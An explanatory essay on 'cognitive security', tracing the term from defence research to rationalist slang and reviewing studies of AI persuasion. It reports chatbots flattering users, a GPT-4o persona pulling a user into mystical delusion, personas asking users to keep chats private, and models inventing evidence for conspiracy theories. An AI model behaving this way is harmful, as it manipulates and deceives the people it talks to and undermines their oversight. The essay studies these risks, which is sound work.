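# Cognitive security ("cogsec"): protecting one's own mind from manipulation by people, media and AI

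## What "cogsec" means and where the term came from

Cogsec, short for cognitive security, means deliberately protecting one's own beliefs and attention from manipulation. The manipulation may come from a salesman, a political movement, a recommendation feed or, the newest concern, a chatbot. The word is online slang used by people who work on AI safety and on the part of Twitter (now X) close to the rationalist community, a movement of bloggers and forum writers who try to reason better.

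In October 2024, for example, people were asking ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to tell them one thing they might not know about themselves. The answers looked insightful, but Simon Willison (2024) warned in *ChatGPT will happily write you a thinly disguised horoscope* that they had about the depth of a horoscope and drew on a memory feature that few users understood. Someone with cogsec in mind might decide not to ask at all. A verdict on one's own character is hard to check, and chatbots tend to flatter users and agree with them, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. People can also go on believing a flattering description, so on this view it is better not to let commercial software supply one.

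In cogsec, people defend their own minds. The attacker can be anyone and need not be acting on purpose. Rationalists have an older term, "epistemic hygiene", for everyday habits that keep beliefs accurate, such as checking sources and noticing bias. The rough difference is that epistemic hygiene guards against one's own mistakes, while cogsec supposes that someone else may gain from them. Ivan Vendrov's term "psychosecurity" is related. Forum readers who discussed it took it as a new way of describing the skill of forming true beliefs, with more emphasis on being hard to exploit and less on being quick.

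### Two other meanings

Defence researchers were using the term years earlier, and used it more broadly. Rand Waltzman had run a $50 million research programme on social media at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In September 2015 he called for a national Center for Cognitive Security, in an article now on the Information Professionals Association's site as *Weaponization of the Information Environment*. His draft plan for the centre, *A Center for Cognitive Security*, already uses the abbreviation COGSEC. The association's podcast, *#1 Rand Waltzman on Cognitive Security*, credits him with coining the term, though he is one of the association's founders.

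On 27 April 2017 Waltzman, by then senior information scientist at RAND, a policy research organisation, presented the idea to a subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In his testimony, in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 115-426*, he explained cognitive security by analogy with a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a server with empty messages until it fails. His example of a cognitive version came from Russia in December 2011, when opponents of the government were organising a demonstration on Twitter under the hashtag Triumfalnaya, the name of the square where they meant to gather. Government supporters used automation to post rubbish under the same hashtag at ten tweets a second. No server went down and Twitter saw no breach of its terms of service, but people looking for instructions couldn't cope with the flood, and the protesters' operation collapsed.

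His written testimony also describes cases of what he called cognitive hacking. In April 2013 a group hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced two explosions in the White House. Share prices fell and recovered within about five minutes, a swing of roughly $136 billion. The attack took a technical break-in and an understanding of how markets would react. In another case, which required no technical skill, somebody in India posted a video of two men being beaten to death, with a caption that falsely identified the victims as Hindus and the mob as Muslim. It took 13,000 troops to put down the violence that followed. Waltzman argued that both attacks worked because they hit a "cognitive vulnerability", a premise that the audience is already disposed to accept because it fits existing fears.

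Waltzman distinguished the field from the study of social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access or information. Social engineers deceive a few individuals to get into a computer system, whereas COGSEC concerns the biases of large public groups, and influencing those groups is the attacker's goal. He also wanted the field to rely on formal models and measurement. In this defence sense of the term, the protected party is a population, and the protectors are institutions. The attackers are foreign states, Russia above all in this testimony, along with terrorists and anyone else who can afford a social media campaign. Waltzman wanted government, the military, the intelligence services, industry, the media, universities and citizens' groups to work together. His proposed centre would set research goals and keep a response team to send out warnings.

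Information-security professionals then brought their own working methods to the problem. The Cognitive Security Collaborative, the best-known group of this kind, formed around SJ Terp and Pablo Breuer. LittleSis, a database of affiliations, also links Breuer to the US Navy, the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command. According to Infosecurity Magazine's profile *SJ Terp*, Terp has run responses to large incidents, set up protection for elections and public health, and built tools for cognitive security operations centres. Those tools include DISARM, formerly AMITT, a set of frameworks for quickly sharing data about disinformation. In *Hacking Ten Million Useful Idiots*, Perlman (2019) urged the audience at the Black Hat security conference to contribute to AMITT and to join a cognitive security "ISAO", an organisation whose members exchange information about threats.

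This sense is still in use. MITRE's *Building Resilience to Cognitive Warfare* (2024) came out of a meeting with the US Department of Defense and the Australian military, and names human cognition as the target. In *Smoke and Mirrors* (2025), Catena, Ditrych and Kovalčíková apply the idea to Russian violations of Polish, Romanian and Estonian airspace. They call these flights a cognitive trap for Europe because either a weak or an excessive response could invite something more reckless. Their institute, EUISS, presents cognitive security as a shift of attention from the adversary's tactics to Europe's own weaknesses.

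The cybersecurity industry uses the phrase in a third sense, which can confuse anyone searching for the other two. Jeb Linton was chief security architect for IBM's Watson, a family of systems that IBM sold as "cognitive computing". In *Security and Risk in the Cognitive Era* (2016), he defined cognitive security as the use of such computing to help existing security tools make sense of unstructured data. Examples in his slides include a blog post about an unfamiliar phishing attack, a researcher's worried Facebook message and an offer of stolen designs on the dark web. Older tools could not read such material, but software that imitates some human thinking might. An article in Small Wars Journal describes IBM's product as the next wave after firewalls, event logs and threat intelligence. In this sense, "cognitive" describes the software that helps a company's security staff protect its network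 from criminals and spies, rather than the thing being protected, although phishing emails perhaps target people's minds too.

### How the word turned inward

The fear behind the personal sense of "cogsec" predates the term. Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing contributor to rationalist forums, imagined software that takes any conclusion, including a moral one, and returns the arguments most likely to convince a chosen audience. He warned that once such software exists, nobody can join a discussion without putting their own values at risk. He also listed a war of ideas, fought with AI, that leaves everybody in effect insane among the less familiar ways AI could end in disaster. His preferred remedy is for AI systems to help people catch errors in their philosophical reasoning, based on a sound theory of what good philosophical reasoning is. Since nobody has such a theory, he would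 pause AI development until somebody does.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave a milder version of the warning in 2020. He expected persuasion tools and defences against them to improve gradually, with a modest net loss in how well societies reason, and thought it unlikely that AI propaganda would drive the world mad. Some of the tools he described already existed in weak form, including software that tests messages on different audiences, feeds that choose what people read, and chatbots. He also described a "coach", a program that follows a conversation and tells the persuader what to say next. He was worried because AI systems could learn from millions of conversations, whereas past propagandists learned slowly from noisy signals. He argued that even a 10% gain in how fast an idea spreads would matter, and that a society that reasons worse would be slower to notice the dangers of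 AI. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

Both men were writing about what would happen to society. Advice on protecting one's own mind came later. By 2023, writers on LessWrong, the rationalists' main forum, were describing the mind as having security holes. One post there warned of "clown attacks", which discredit an idea by making ridiculous people its visible supporters. The vocabulary also suited TPOT, or "this part of Twitter". Know Your Meme's *Postrat-tpot* describes TPOT as a loose network of accounts that emerged around the time of the pandemic, many of them run by former rationalists with a new interest in spirituality and the occult. It is unclear who first used "cogsec" there to mean the defence of a single mind.

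The word reached a wider public in 2025. In July the technology site Futurism put the label "CogSec" above Joe Wilkins's *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis*, a story about the venture capitalist Geoff Lewis. Wilkins doesn't use the word in the story itself. Soon afterwards Kyle Harrison, another technology investor, wrote *The Cogsec Chronicles*, an issue of his newsletter Investing 101 devoted to the subject.

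Harrison's essay shows the change of meaning. He takes the term from Waltzman's testimony, which he treats as its first appearance although it had appeared two years earlier, and quotes the phrase about cognitive biases "in large public groups". But his conclusion is about individuals. People blame the herd, the printing press or ChatGPT for what they come to believe, he writes, when "the accountability stays with you". He recommends private defences, chiefly writing to find out what one thinks and reading long, difficult books, and leaves out Waltzman's centre, response team and coordinated national effort.

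Harrison goes further and tells readers to choose beliefs worth having and then become propagandists for them, citing a film monologue about how it does not matter whether such beliefs are true. This advice is hard to reconcile with epistemic hygiene, because a person could follow it, resist every outside influence and still be wrong about most things.

### Where the meanings meet

By 2026 the personal and defence senses of the term were merging, and scholars were trying to settle on one definition. *Defining Comprehensive Cognitive Security in the Digital Era*, a literature review, argues that the field often lacks clear definitions. It proposes defining cognitive security as a state and a process in which malign influence "is incapable of altering human cognition", a standard that no one meets. *Cognitive Security*, a preprint with a similar aim, extends the protection to "the human mind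 and other Cognitive Assets". COGSEC.org's *What is Cognitive Security?* includes both the industry's sense and the one about manipulation. It also takes the political position that top-down control by governments will not solve the world's information problems, so citizens need the education and tools to solve them themselves.

The Cognitive Security Task Force at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI began as a group of students and researchers. Its co-directors, Peggy Yin and Julie Heng, begin *Rethinking Cognitive Security in the Age of Generative AI* with military programmes in the United States, China, Japan and NATO, but their definition also fits personal cogsec. It covers protecting perception, reasoning and judgment from "unauthorized access" and "hazardous influence", and they write of sovereignty over one's inner life. They compare a cognitive state to the final draft of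 a document, and a cognitive process to the version history that shows how the draft was made. Older propaganda changed what people saw and heard, but Yin and Heng say newer operations target how people weigh that information. A victim may not notice, because the attack affects the same faculties they would need to detect it.

Yin and Heng considered other frames, such as cognitive liberty and mental privacy, but chose security partly because engineers use the word for continuing attention to design, vulnerability and repair. They therefore want an inventory of exploitable features in AI products, modelled on the public lists of software flaws, so that developers can fix them before release. They also plan an open toolkit for testing applications and a school curriculum. As in the online sense of the term, the aim is to protect the individual mind, but companies, schools and regulators share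 the work. Others have made similar proposals. In an opinion piece summarised by VUB, the Brussels university, Vincent Ginis and Sam Klein ask for a coalition to safeguard minds, similar to the existing one that protects software from AI-driven attacks. Jacob Steinhardt (2026), in *Cognitive security as an AI safety cause area*, proposes the subject to AI safety researchers as a field of work. Interest in the defence world now extends to the brain itself, which James Giordano (2026) lectures on as a target in *Substrate Vulnerability*.

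The most thorough borrowing from computing is K. Melton's. Security professionals call the places where an attacker can get in the attack surface, a technique that makes use of a flaw an exploit, and the repair a patch. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before its owner knows of it. A penetration test, or pentest, is an attack that the owner orders, to find the holes first. Melton (2026), in *Intro to Reality Pentesting*, proposes running such tests on human perception, and to show where the tester would look she divides the mind and its surroundings into five layers:

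- The sensory interface takes in sights and sounds and also gives things out. A voice is output that a scammer can record and clone.
- The "NeuroCompiler" sorts the input into safe or threatening, familiar or new, before the person is aware of it. Melton equates it with the fast, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, and believes that most attacks land here.
- The "Mind Kernel" stores beliefs, memories and identity. An attacker who reaches it can change how a person forms beliefs, so that even accurate news ends up supporting the false picture.
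- The "Mesh" is the shared outlook of a group.
- The "Cultural Substrate" is the stock of myths and assumptions beneath a whole civilisation.

In Melton's model, the NeuroCompiler can turn its output directly into behaviour, as when somebody ducks a thrown object, without passing through the layer that holds doubt and deliberation. This helps people survive, but Melton writes that it is also a wide-open back door. An adversary can also use the Mesh. In her thought experiment, an adversary identifies an organisation's five most trusted employees, shapes what they read for eighteen months, and lets them change everybody else. The example counts against a purely personal cogsec, and Melton herself thinks individual resilience is necessary but irrelevant at the scale of a civilisation.

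The security writer Bruce Schneier brought the essay to a large audience on 1 April 2026. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Security*, Schneier (2026) called the parallels with computer systems fascinating and said he had never heard cognition described this way. Waltzman's denial-of-service comparison shows that the general parallel is older, though the five layers may be new. Some of Schneier's readers were less enthusiastic. One was wary of any comparison between brains and computers because it tends to confuse more than it clarifies. Another pointed out that Melton is not a neurologist, and a third wrote that the metaphor was "doing a lot of unpaid labor".

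These are short blog comments, and none of the three identifies a specific mistake. Melton is more critical of the comparison. She calls the patching metaphor "also misleading", because a company can update thousands of machines overnight, while a person has to change their habits, reading, reflexes and the people they spend time with. Computers can keep logs of what happened to them, but people have no such record to check whether a false belief arose by itself or came from an influence operation. A network's owner can authorise a test without telling every user, but no one has worked out what the equivalent consent would be for a mind.

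"Zero-day" fits worst of all, because it implies a secret flaw that stops being dangerous soon after its discovery, once the maker releases a fix. By Melton's own account, the biases are thoroughly documented and similar across populations, which is why she calls them a targeting manual. People can still exploit them long after psychologists published them.

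## The case for guarding one's own mind

The case for personal cogsec holds even if the comparison with software is loose. People's feelings about an idea, or about themselves, can change for reasons unrelated to truth, often without their noticing. A company that tests messages on millions of users can learn which ones have this effect without understanding why. AI makes such testing cheaper, and a chatbot can also tailor its words to the person reading them. If Yin and Heng are right that victims may not notice manipulation, waiting for signs of it is a poor way to protect oneself.

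Nobody else has much reason to protect a person's mind from manipulation. Ginis and Klein, in the opinion piece that VUB summarises, point out that human attention, unlike software, has no owner who will pay to protect it. People who are manipulated often don't realise it even in hindsight, whereas victims of a cyberattack eventually find out. Ginis and Klein use this to argue for shared defences, but until those exist it is also a reason for people to protect themselves, particularly if the precautions take little effort.

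### Clown attacks

*AI Safety is Dropping the Ball on Clown Attacks*, a 2023 LessWrong post by a user whom commenters call Trevor, begins with the claim that social status affects which thoughts people are willing to have. If the people seen holding an idea are ridiculous, others avoid it for fear of looking like one of them. An attacker who wants to bury an idea therefore doesn't need to refute or censor it.

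Trevor's examples include right-wing cranks talking about Edward Snowden's revelations of mass surveillance, and opponents of economic growth being the main people to ask whether new technology will keep improving life. He also cites the theory that Covid-19 leaked from a laboratory, which he says ended up among the beliefs of right-wing clowns just when its probability mattered to anyone trying to understand the pandemic.

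The effect can sustain itself, because once enough people look down on an idea, those who pursue it lose status and others have good reason to avoid it. It is also hard to trace, since every cause has some embarrassing supporters and nobody can easily tell a planted one from a volunteer. One commenter added that activist movements produce the same result without planning to, when members mock the easiest opponent they can find and that opponent becomes the face of the other side. This makes the mechanism more believable, but it also means that an attacker is less necessary to produce the effect.

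Trevor treats clown attacks as one example of the manipulation techniques a large platform could discover with multi-armed bandit algorithms. The name comes from the problem of a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown odds, who tries each one and gradually puts more coins into those that pay best. A social media company can similarly show different combinations of posts to different users, measure what they do next, and show the successful combinations more often. Academic psychologists need to think of a hypothesis first and can run only so many studies, whereas the algorithm can work without a hypothesis if it has a great many users in one controlled setting and a number to maximise.

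A platform can also try a method on someone it hasn't studied closely if the method has worked on similar people. Trevor lists measurements that might help, including how fast people scroll past different subjects, tiny facial movements, and heart rate. A difference of a few milliseconds means nothing in one person, but it may be part of a pattern across billions of hours of recordings. Language models can read the posts too, whereas older systems only counted the reactions to them.

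All this works best where the result is easy to count. A platform can measure whether a user came back the next day, and Trevor explains why no company can safely stop trying to improve that number. In his thought experiment, four platforms each look for ways to add three minutes to everyone's daily use. When people reach nine hours a day, the managers of one platform recoil and stop looking. The other platforms' algorithms then take its users' time, and it loses its place in the market.

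Beliefs are harder to measure than screen habits. Trevor accepts that nobody can see directly into a mind and that the algorithm is useless without something to measure, so a platform trying to change opinions would have to rely on indirect signs of them. He quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who described this kind of constant experiment on consumers in 2014 and thought that much would depend on whether the power to predict people could become the power to manage them. Trevor makes a fair case that it could for screen habits, but he offers no comparable measurement for political or moral opinions.

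He nevertheless says, with more than 70% confidence, that clown attacks are common and that governments or intelligence agencies use them on purpose. He also thinks companies have probably built and tested powerful systems for steering thought. He reasons that discovering such techniques would require covert experiments on huge numbers of people, which the biggest platforms and spy agencies have the means to run. But having the means to run such experiments isn't evidence that they did. He calls his case mathematically provable, though when a reader questioned this, he said he meant a statistical induction. He also concedes that a world in which such technology had succeeded would look much like a world without it, yet he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks their mind is safe, which makes it hard to see what evidence could count against him.

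Some readers who liked the idea also wanted evidence. One thought there was about a 70% chance that somebody had done this deliberately, with the lab-leak theory as a good candidate, but saw no sign that the practice was widespread or that AI companies used it. The same reader noted that the heads of the major AI companies had signed a statement calling advanced AI a possible existential risk, which made people who worry about AI look more respectable. Another argued that cranks had not taken over the subject, since Snowden had given widely watched interviews to John Oliver, MSNBC and Vice, and the New York Times had covered him favourably. Trevor later said he had panicked and written the post too fast, but he stood by its main claims.

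His advice depends on those claims to varying degrees. He tells people to stop reasoning from vague impressions or, since that is hard, to stop spending hours a day in feeds that create them. He also tells them to cover their webcams, read on paper, and replace the phone by the bed with a clock costing $30 at most. He uses a wireless keyboard so that his laptop's motion sensors can't pick up his typing. A webcam cover protects people's opinions only if someone is recording their faces in order to change those opinions. Spending less time in feeds makes sense even if the companies running them want only advertising money, because a feed that maximises return visits will distort people's impressions.

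He also suggests that when an idea feels embarrassing or faintly disreputable, people try to trace the feeling to its source, though he warns that they probably won't remember the clowns. If they find no argument behind the feeling, the idea deserves another look. One commenter liked a lot of the post but doubted that personal precautions would help AI safety researchers much. A clown attack on a group works by lowering the public's opinion of it, and members can't prevent that by covering their own cameras.

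### Whether minds break like software

The sharpest criticism came from a commenter who called the post fun and said that "basically nothing in it is true". The commenter wrote that throughout history, people have been able to discredit an idea by attributing it to someone of low status, so the trick is hardly a zero-day. More importantly, the commenter argued, people are far more robust than software. A zero-day in an operating system can give an attacker total control of the machine, while the human equivalent is something like junk food, which might get a person to eat 5% more calories a day. On this view manipulation is real, but most of it is companies trying to hold people's attention and sell them things.

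Another reader thought the calorie example showed how little the comparison proves. Most people alive today, this reader argued, are in effect mentally ruled by a religion, a party, a nation or some mixture of these, and nobody needed a secret back door into their minds to capture them. Known methods are enough to ruin lives and make people act against their own interests. There are also many stages between today's political lobbying and total control, and a technology could be dangerous long before it reached the last stage.

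The two commenters are talking about different amounts of time. A religion or a nation usually influences someone from childhood, with support from parents, neighbours and sometimes the law. Its success shows that outside influence can have a lasting effect on a mind, but it is little evidence of whether an app could do the same in a month. The 5% figure is an illustration, not a measurement, but even an effect that small could add up if a feed or chatbot had it every day, just as eating 5% too much every day leads to weight gain. Experiments on AI persuasion mostly measure short-term effects.

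Trevor answered that the flaw is old, but that modern systems have been exploiting it far more powerfully for less than a decade. He gives no figures for the increase. If he is right, the situation resembles Melton's targeting manual more than a zero-day. Another commenter thought that what Trevor called mind control was a set of small, slow effects that are barely noticeable in one person but could still determine whether a movement succeeds. This is the most defensible reading of the post, but it gives an individual reader less reason to feel under attack.

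### One conversation with ChatGPT

Adele Lopez, who also writes on LessWrong, worries about systems that change what people think of themselves. In 2025 she collected 115 cases of what she calls AI parasitism, in which a chatbot takes on a persona that seems to have awakened, often with a lot of mystical talk about spirals, and the user starts to promote it. The personas tended to generate text complaining about how AI companies treat them and expressing a wish to awaken others like themselves. Users shared "seeds", short prompts that bring out a similar persona in a new conversation. In 35 of the cases, the user and chatbot had started a project such as an online community, a website or a manifesto. Lopez loosely estimated that 2,000 to 10,000 people had been affected in some way.

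She lacked a record of how it begins, because people seldom publish their most vulnerable conversations and some chatbots had asked users to keep them private. In October 2025 she published a study of the only transcript she had found that seemed to start at the beginning. The transcript dated from that July, and the model was very likely GPT-4o, the version of ChatGPT then available to free users.

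The user opened with a short seed, asked the chatbot about its supposed deeper layer, and then asked whether it knew anything about him. ChatGPT answered with a cold reading, the fortune-teller's technique of making likely guesses and letting the listener remember the ones that fit. Lopez noticed that ChatGPT would make a mystical statement, explain it in sensible terms with proper caveats, and then return to the mystical language as though the caveats had settled the matter. She thinks this satisfied the user's doubts while getting him used to thinking in mystical terms. Soon ChatGPT was retelling one of his childhood memories as a myth. He had supplied very few details, and at ChatGPT's suggestion he let it write his side of the exchange.

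The conversation then went in cycles. In each, ChatGPT presented a lost part of the user's self, told a story about it, named a gift it brought, and declared the user reunited with it, often with a small ritual to make the change last. The early parts were gentle, with names such as Flame and Forbidden Joy. The description of one part included tightness in the throat. The user later complained of a tight throat when he couldn't say what he wanted to, although Lopez allows that he might have described it that way anyway. This stage ended in an emotional scene and a vow never to abandon the rediscovered part again.

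After the vow, the new parts were meant to change him. One was an offer to rewrite the story of his life. Another was magical thinking, presented as more real than logic, along with an imaginary companion. The last was a reformed identity as a person who acts in the world, which he could reach only by accepting the others. He accepted each in turn and immediately asked ChatGPT what he should do.

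He later published code, made a video and started a fundraising page that raised nothing. When he became afraid that strangers had broken into his chat and stolen his rituals, he seemed to Lopez to be close to seeing that the magic wasn't real, but ChatGPT gave him a story that explained the problem away. He could barely afford housing, and ChatGPT assured him that he could "invoke" material support. Lopez, who says she isn't a psychologist, doesn't claim that he was psychotic, but he did express delusional ideas later in the transcript.

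She concludes that the weak point is a person's self-image, and her rule is "Thou shalt not allow another to modify thine self-image". People who come to see themselves as a certain kind of person start acting like one, and feel they are acting for their own reasons. She suspects that ordinary sycophancy leads to delusions in the same way, by persuading users that they are more important than they are.

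Taken literally, the rule would forbid most friendships, and Lopez says it is probably too strong. She suggests possible exceptions for trusted relationships and for therapy with a human, and thinks it is fair to appeal to someone's sense of honour when they are about to break a promise. People can and often should learn about themselves from what others tell them. She advises reconsidering afterwards, away from the conversation, and leaving if someone keeps pressing for it on the spot. This rule is much easier to follow, and it would also have covered the ChatGPT horoscopes of 2024, since a person could read the flattering verdict, close the window and decide the next day whether it was true.

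Lopez also gives readers a chance to practise. Near the start she remarks that they are, after all, good rationalists who care about their cogsec, and she later admits in a footnote that this was an example of the technique.

### Role-play or manipulation

Lopez suspects that the model had aims of its own. A chatbot can act in the world only through its user, so one with its own aims would want a bolder user, and the cycles pushed him to be bolder. She argues that a model that was only flattering him would have told him he was already doing enough. She also found a seed posted online whose instructions closely matched the steps she had already written down, including one to disguise the process as spiritual authenticity. She admits that a human user may have played a large part in devising the technique.

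One commenter, after seeing screenshots of the early conversation, offered a simpler explanation. The user had asked for a character, and ChatGPT treated the request as creative writing. It held back at first. When he invited it to guess things about him, it moved towards playing a fortune-teller, and because he seemed to enjoy that, it went further. The commenter compared this to two people who agree to play master and slave, until one forgets that it is a game and gets hurt. The sensible lesson would be to take care with that sort of game and make its limits clearer, rather than to stop people from talking to each other.

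Lopez agreed with most of this account of how the persona arose, but disagreed about what happened once the user began to take the character seriously. From then on, she argued, the model was playing a character in real life, and characters have motives. In her view, imitating purposeful behaviour is itself purposeful behaviour when it has real effects on a real person, however it arose. A more capable model in the same position might manipulate the user because the story seemed to call for it, and would do so more skilfully.

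Other readers tried to find out how much of the behaviour came from the prompt. Lopez had tentatively traced the seed to Robert Grant's followers. One reader, who described Grant as a sacred-geometry guru, thought people had written the prompts, which then spread and improved like any other meme. Lopez replied that this seed was only 24 words long, so most of the behaviour must have been in the model already. A commenter who tried a prompt on GPT-4o through the API reported that the model basically ignored it, but that a variant closer to the public ChatGPT sounded like a therapist. With the randomness turned up, the variant's replies resembled an attempt at hypnotism. When Lopez tried one of the seeds on ChatGPT 5, the replies had much the same mood but were more carefully presented as a story.

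These trials are informal, and Lopez noticed the single case because its user had promoted it online. The same selection weakens her point about flattery, as she partly acknowledges, because users who started projects were the easiest to find. The role-play explanation fits the early screenshots at least as well as hers, and she withheld parts of the transcript for the user's privacy, so outsiders can't fully check how much he led the chatbot. The dispute matters less for people defending their own minds, because refusing to take on a new identity mid-conversation protects them equally whether the chatbot is scheming or playing a role. It matters more for predicting how later models will behave, and there Lopez doesn't rely on personal caution. She says that her advice won't make anyone invulnerable and that the only real solution is not to build a superpersuader, an AI able to talk almost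 anyone into almost anything.

### When good habits are not enough

A LessWrong writer who works on AI governance and policy describes these fields as extremely adversarial and full of propaganda. The writer finds that people in them are often too soft, behaving as if epistemic hygiene or more rationality would be enough, and proposes putting "mind conditioning" at the centre of cognitive security instead. The complaint has some force. Checking sources helps a person decide whether a claim is true, but the man in Lopez's transcript was getting used to a way of talking about himself and had few claims to check.

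*Human Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 essay, borrows a term from machine learning for the ways experience changes a person, including habits, addictions, traumas and AI psychosis (the popular label for delusions that grow during long chatbot use). In machine learning, fine-tuning means further training that adjusts a finished model. According to the essay, no ordinary word covers all of these changes, because "learning" is too narrow and "change" is too broad. If people change in this way simply by spending time with something, it can happen without an attacker and without a moment at which the victim could have said no.

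In a LessWrong discussion of whether chatbots affect people this way, one reader had been sure they would notice, then realized that someone already affected would say the same. This reader, who had used chatbots for more than a thousand hours, decided to distrust any long-term plan based on their own emotional reactions to the models. Another reader believed that since 2024 some models could affect even LessWrong readers this way, and described a personal reckoning during a break from them.

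A third reader uses a "single point of failure check". When conversations with one person lead somewhere unusual, this reader briefly sets aside the arguments and evidence and considers how much depends on that person alone. The check works without a theory of manipulation or a judgement about anyone's motives. It would have given Lopez's user a reason to stop early, because ChatGPT was the only source for his lost selves.

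## How easily AI can change a person's mind

Precautions like these take little effort, but how much anyone needs them depends on how well manipulation works, and there is a good case that it works badly. A research review posted on LessWrong covers the standard techniques. The best known, the foot in the door, means getting someone to agree to a small request so that they will agree to a bigger one later. In several meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies, its average correlation with compliance is only about .15 to .17. The door in the face starts with an outrageous request and retreats to a reasonable one. It gets more people to say yes, but a 2012 meta-analysis found no statistically significant effect on whether they did what they had agreed to. Flattery makes people like the flatterer but doesn't reliably bring other benefits.

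Two famous stories of mass manipulation have also been discredited. The 1957 study in which subliminal messages supposedly increased Coca-Cola sales was fabricated. Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that claimed to target voters by personality, admitted it hadn't used this method in Donald Trump's campaign. The reviewer concludes that superpersuasion of individuals is not yet a serious threat, and worries more about people becoming dependent on chatbots over a long period.

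The foot-in-the-door effect is stronger than its correlations make it look. Squaring them shows that the technique explains only 2 to 3% of the variation in behaviour. But if there are two groups of equal size and half of all the people comply, a correlation of .16 means that 58% comply with the technique and 42% without it. The review also reports much stronger effects from social pressure. When everyone else in the room gives an obviously wrong answer, people go along with it about a third of the time. Most of this evidence is about people persuading people, usually with one technique at a time.

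### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Experiments on AI persuasion have found larger effects than the sceptics' case suggests. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment, in which 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. People rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 percentage points, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. An effect of 10 points means that the average answer moved a tenth of the way along the scale, not that one person in ten changed sides.

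A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved people's views by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the model was 41% more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

The researchers also tested what makes a model persuasive. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Extra training also helped. In the most successful method, a second model predicted how persuasive each of at least a dozen possible replies would be, and the chatbot sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the effect of open models and made a small one at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Some psychological approaches, such as recasting an issue in terms of the listener's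 moral values, did worse than simply telling the model to persuade.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many reasons, which doesn't look much like a zero-day, an attack on a previously unknown flaw. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model combining every advantage would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1, but that about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate. The inaccuracies may be a by-product of persuasion rather than a cause of it, since telling one model to make things up increased its errors without making it more persuasive.

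In another large study, published in Nature the same month, Lin and colleagues randomly assigned voters to chatbots that argued for one candidate or the other. Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that two months before the 2024 US election, in a sample of about 2,300 Americans, a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. When the researchers stopped the model from using facts, it became far less persuasive.

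Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, compare these results with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one point. About a third of the chatbots' effect remained after a month. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so the effect didn't depend on hiding that aim. But they had agreed to take part in the conversation, and a voter at home can leave it at any time.

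### Better than a champion debater

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. They compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. People didn't know whether their partner was human.

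| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with control (points) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The coaching gave debaters eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. It helped a little, though the improvement could have been chance. The debaters had been writing 54 words per message and taking 95 seconds, while the AI sent 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. In both sets of experiments, AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can say. Readers also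 weren't good at checking what it said, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up.

The same researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect among them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The sceptics are therefore right that even the best persuader yet tested loses most of its effect within a year. But each person had discussed an issue only briefly. A chatbot that someone talks to every evening could renew the effect before it wore off, though nobody has tested this.

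### False beliefs and real actions

Political opinions are partly matters of taste, and more facts may even do voters good, so conspiracy theories are a harder test. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points and lowered it by 12.1, and the difference between the two effects could be due to chance. Ordinary GPT-4o changed belief about as much in both directions. There was no control group without a persuasive conversation, but similar earlier experiments had found almost no change in such groups.

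One participant in a set of experiments began 49% confident that the government uses aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%. It fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Corrections generally worked, leaving people less convinced than when they started. But participants were corrected straight away, by another copy of the model that rebutted the specific false claims they had just heard. Someone whose beliefs shift while using a chatbot at home may never get a correction. Participants also rated the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy theory as more informative and more collaborative than the one that argued against it.

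Among newer models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 usually ignored the instruction to mislead and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments had reduced its effect by about two-thirds. The remaining effect shows that a chatbot can mislead people by choosing which true statements to present.

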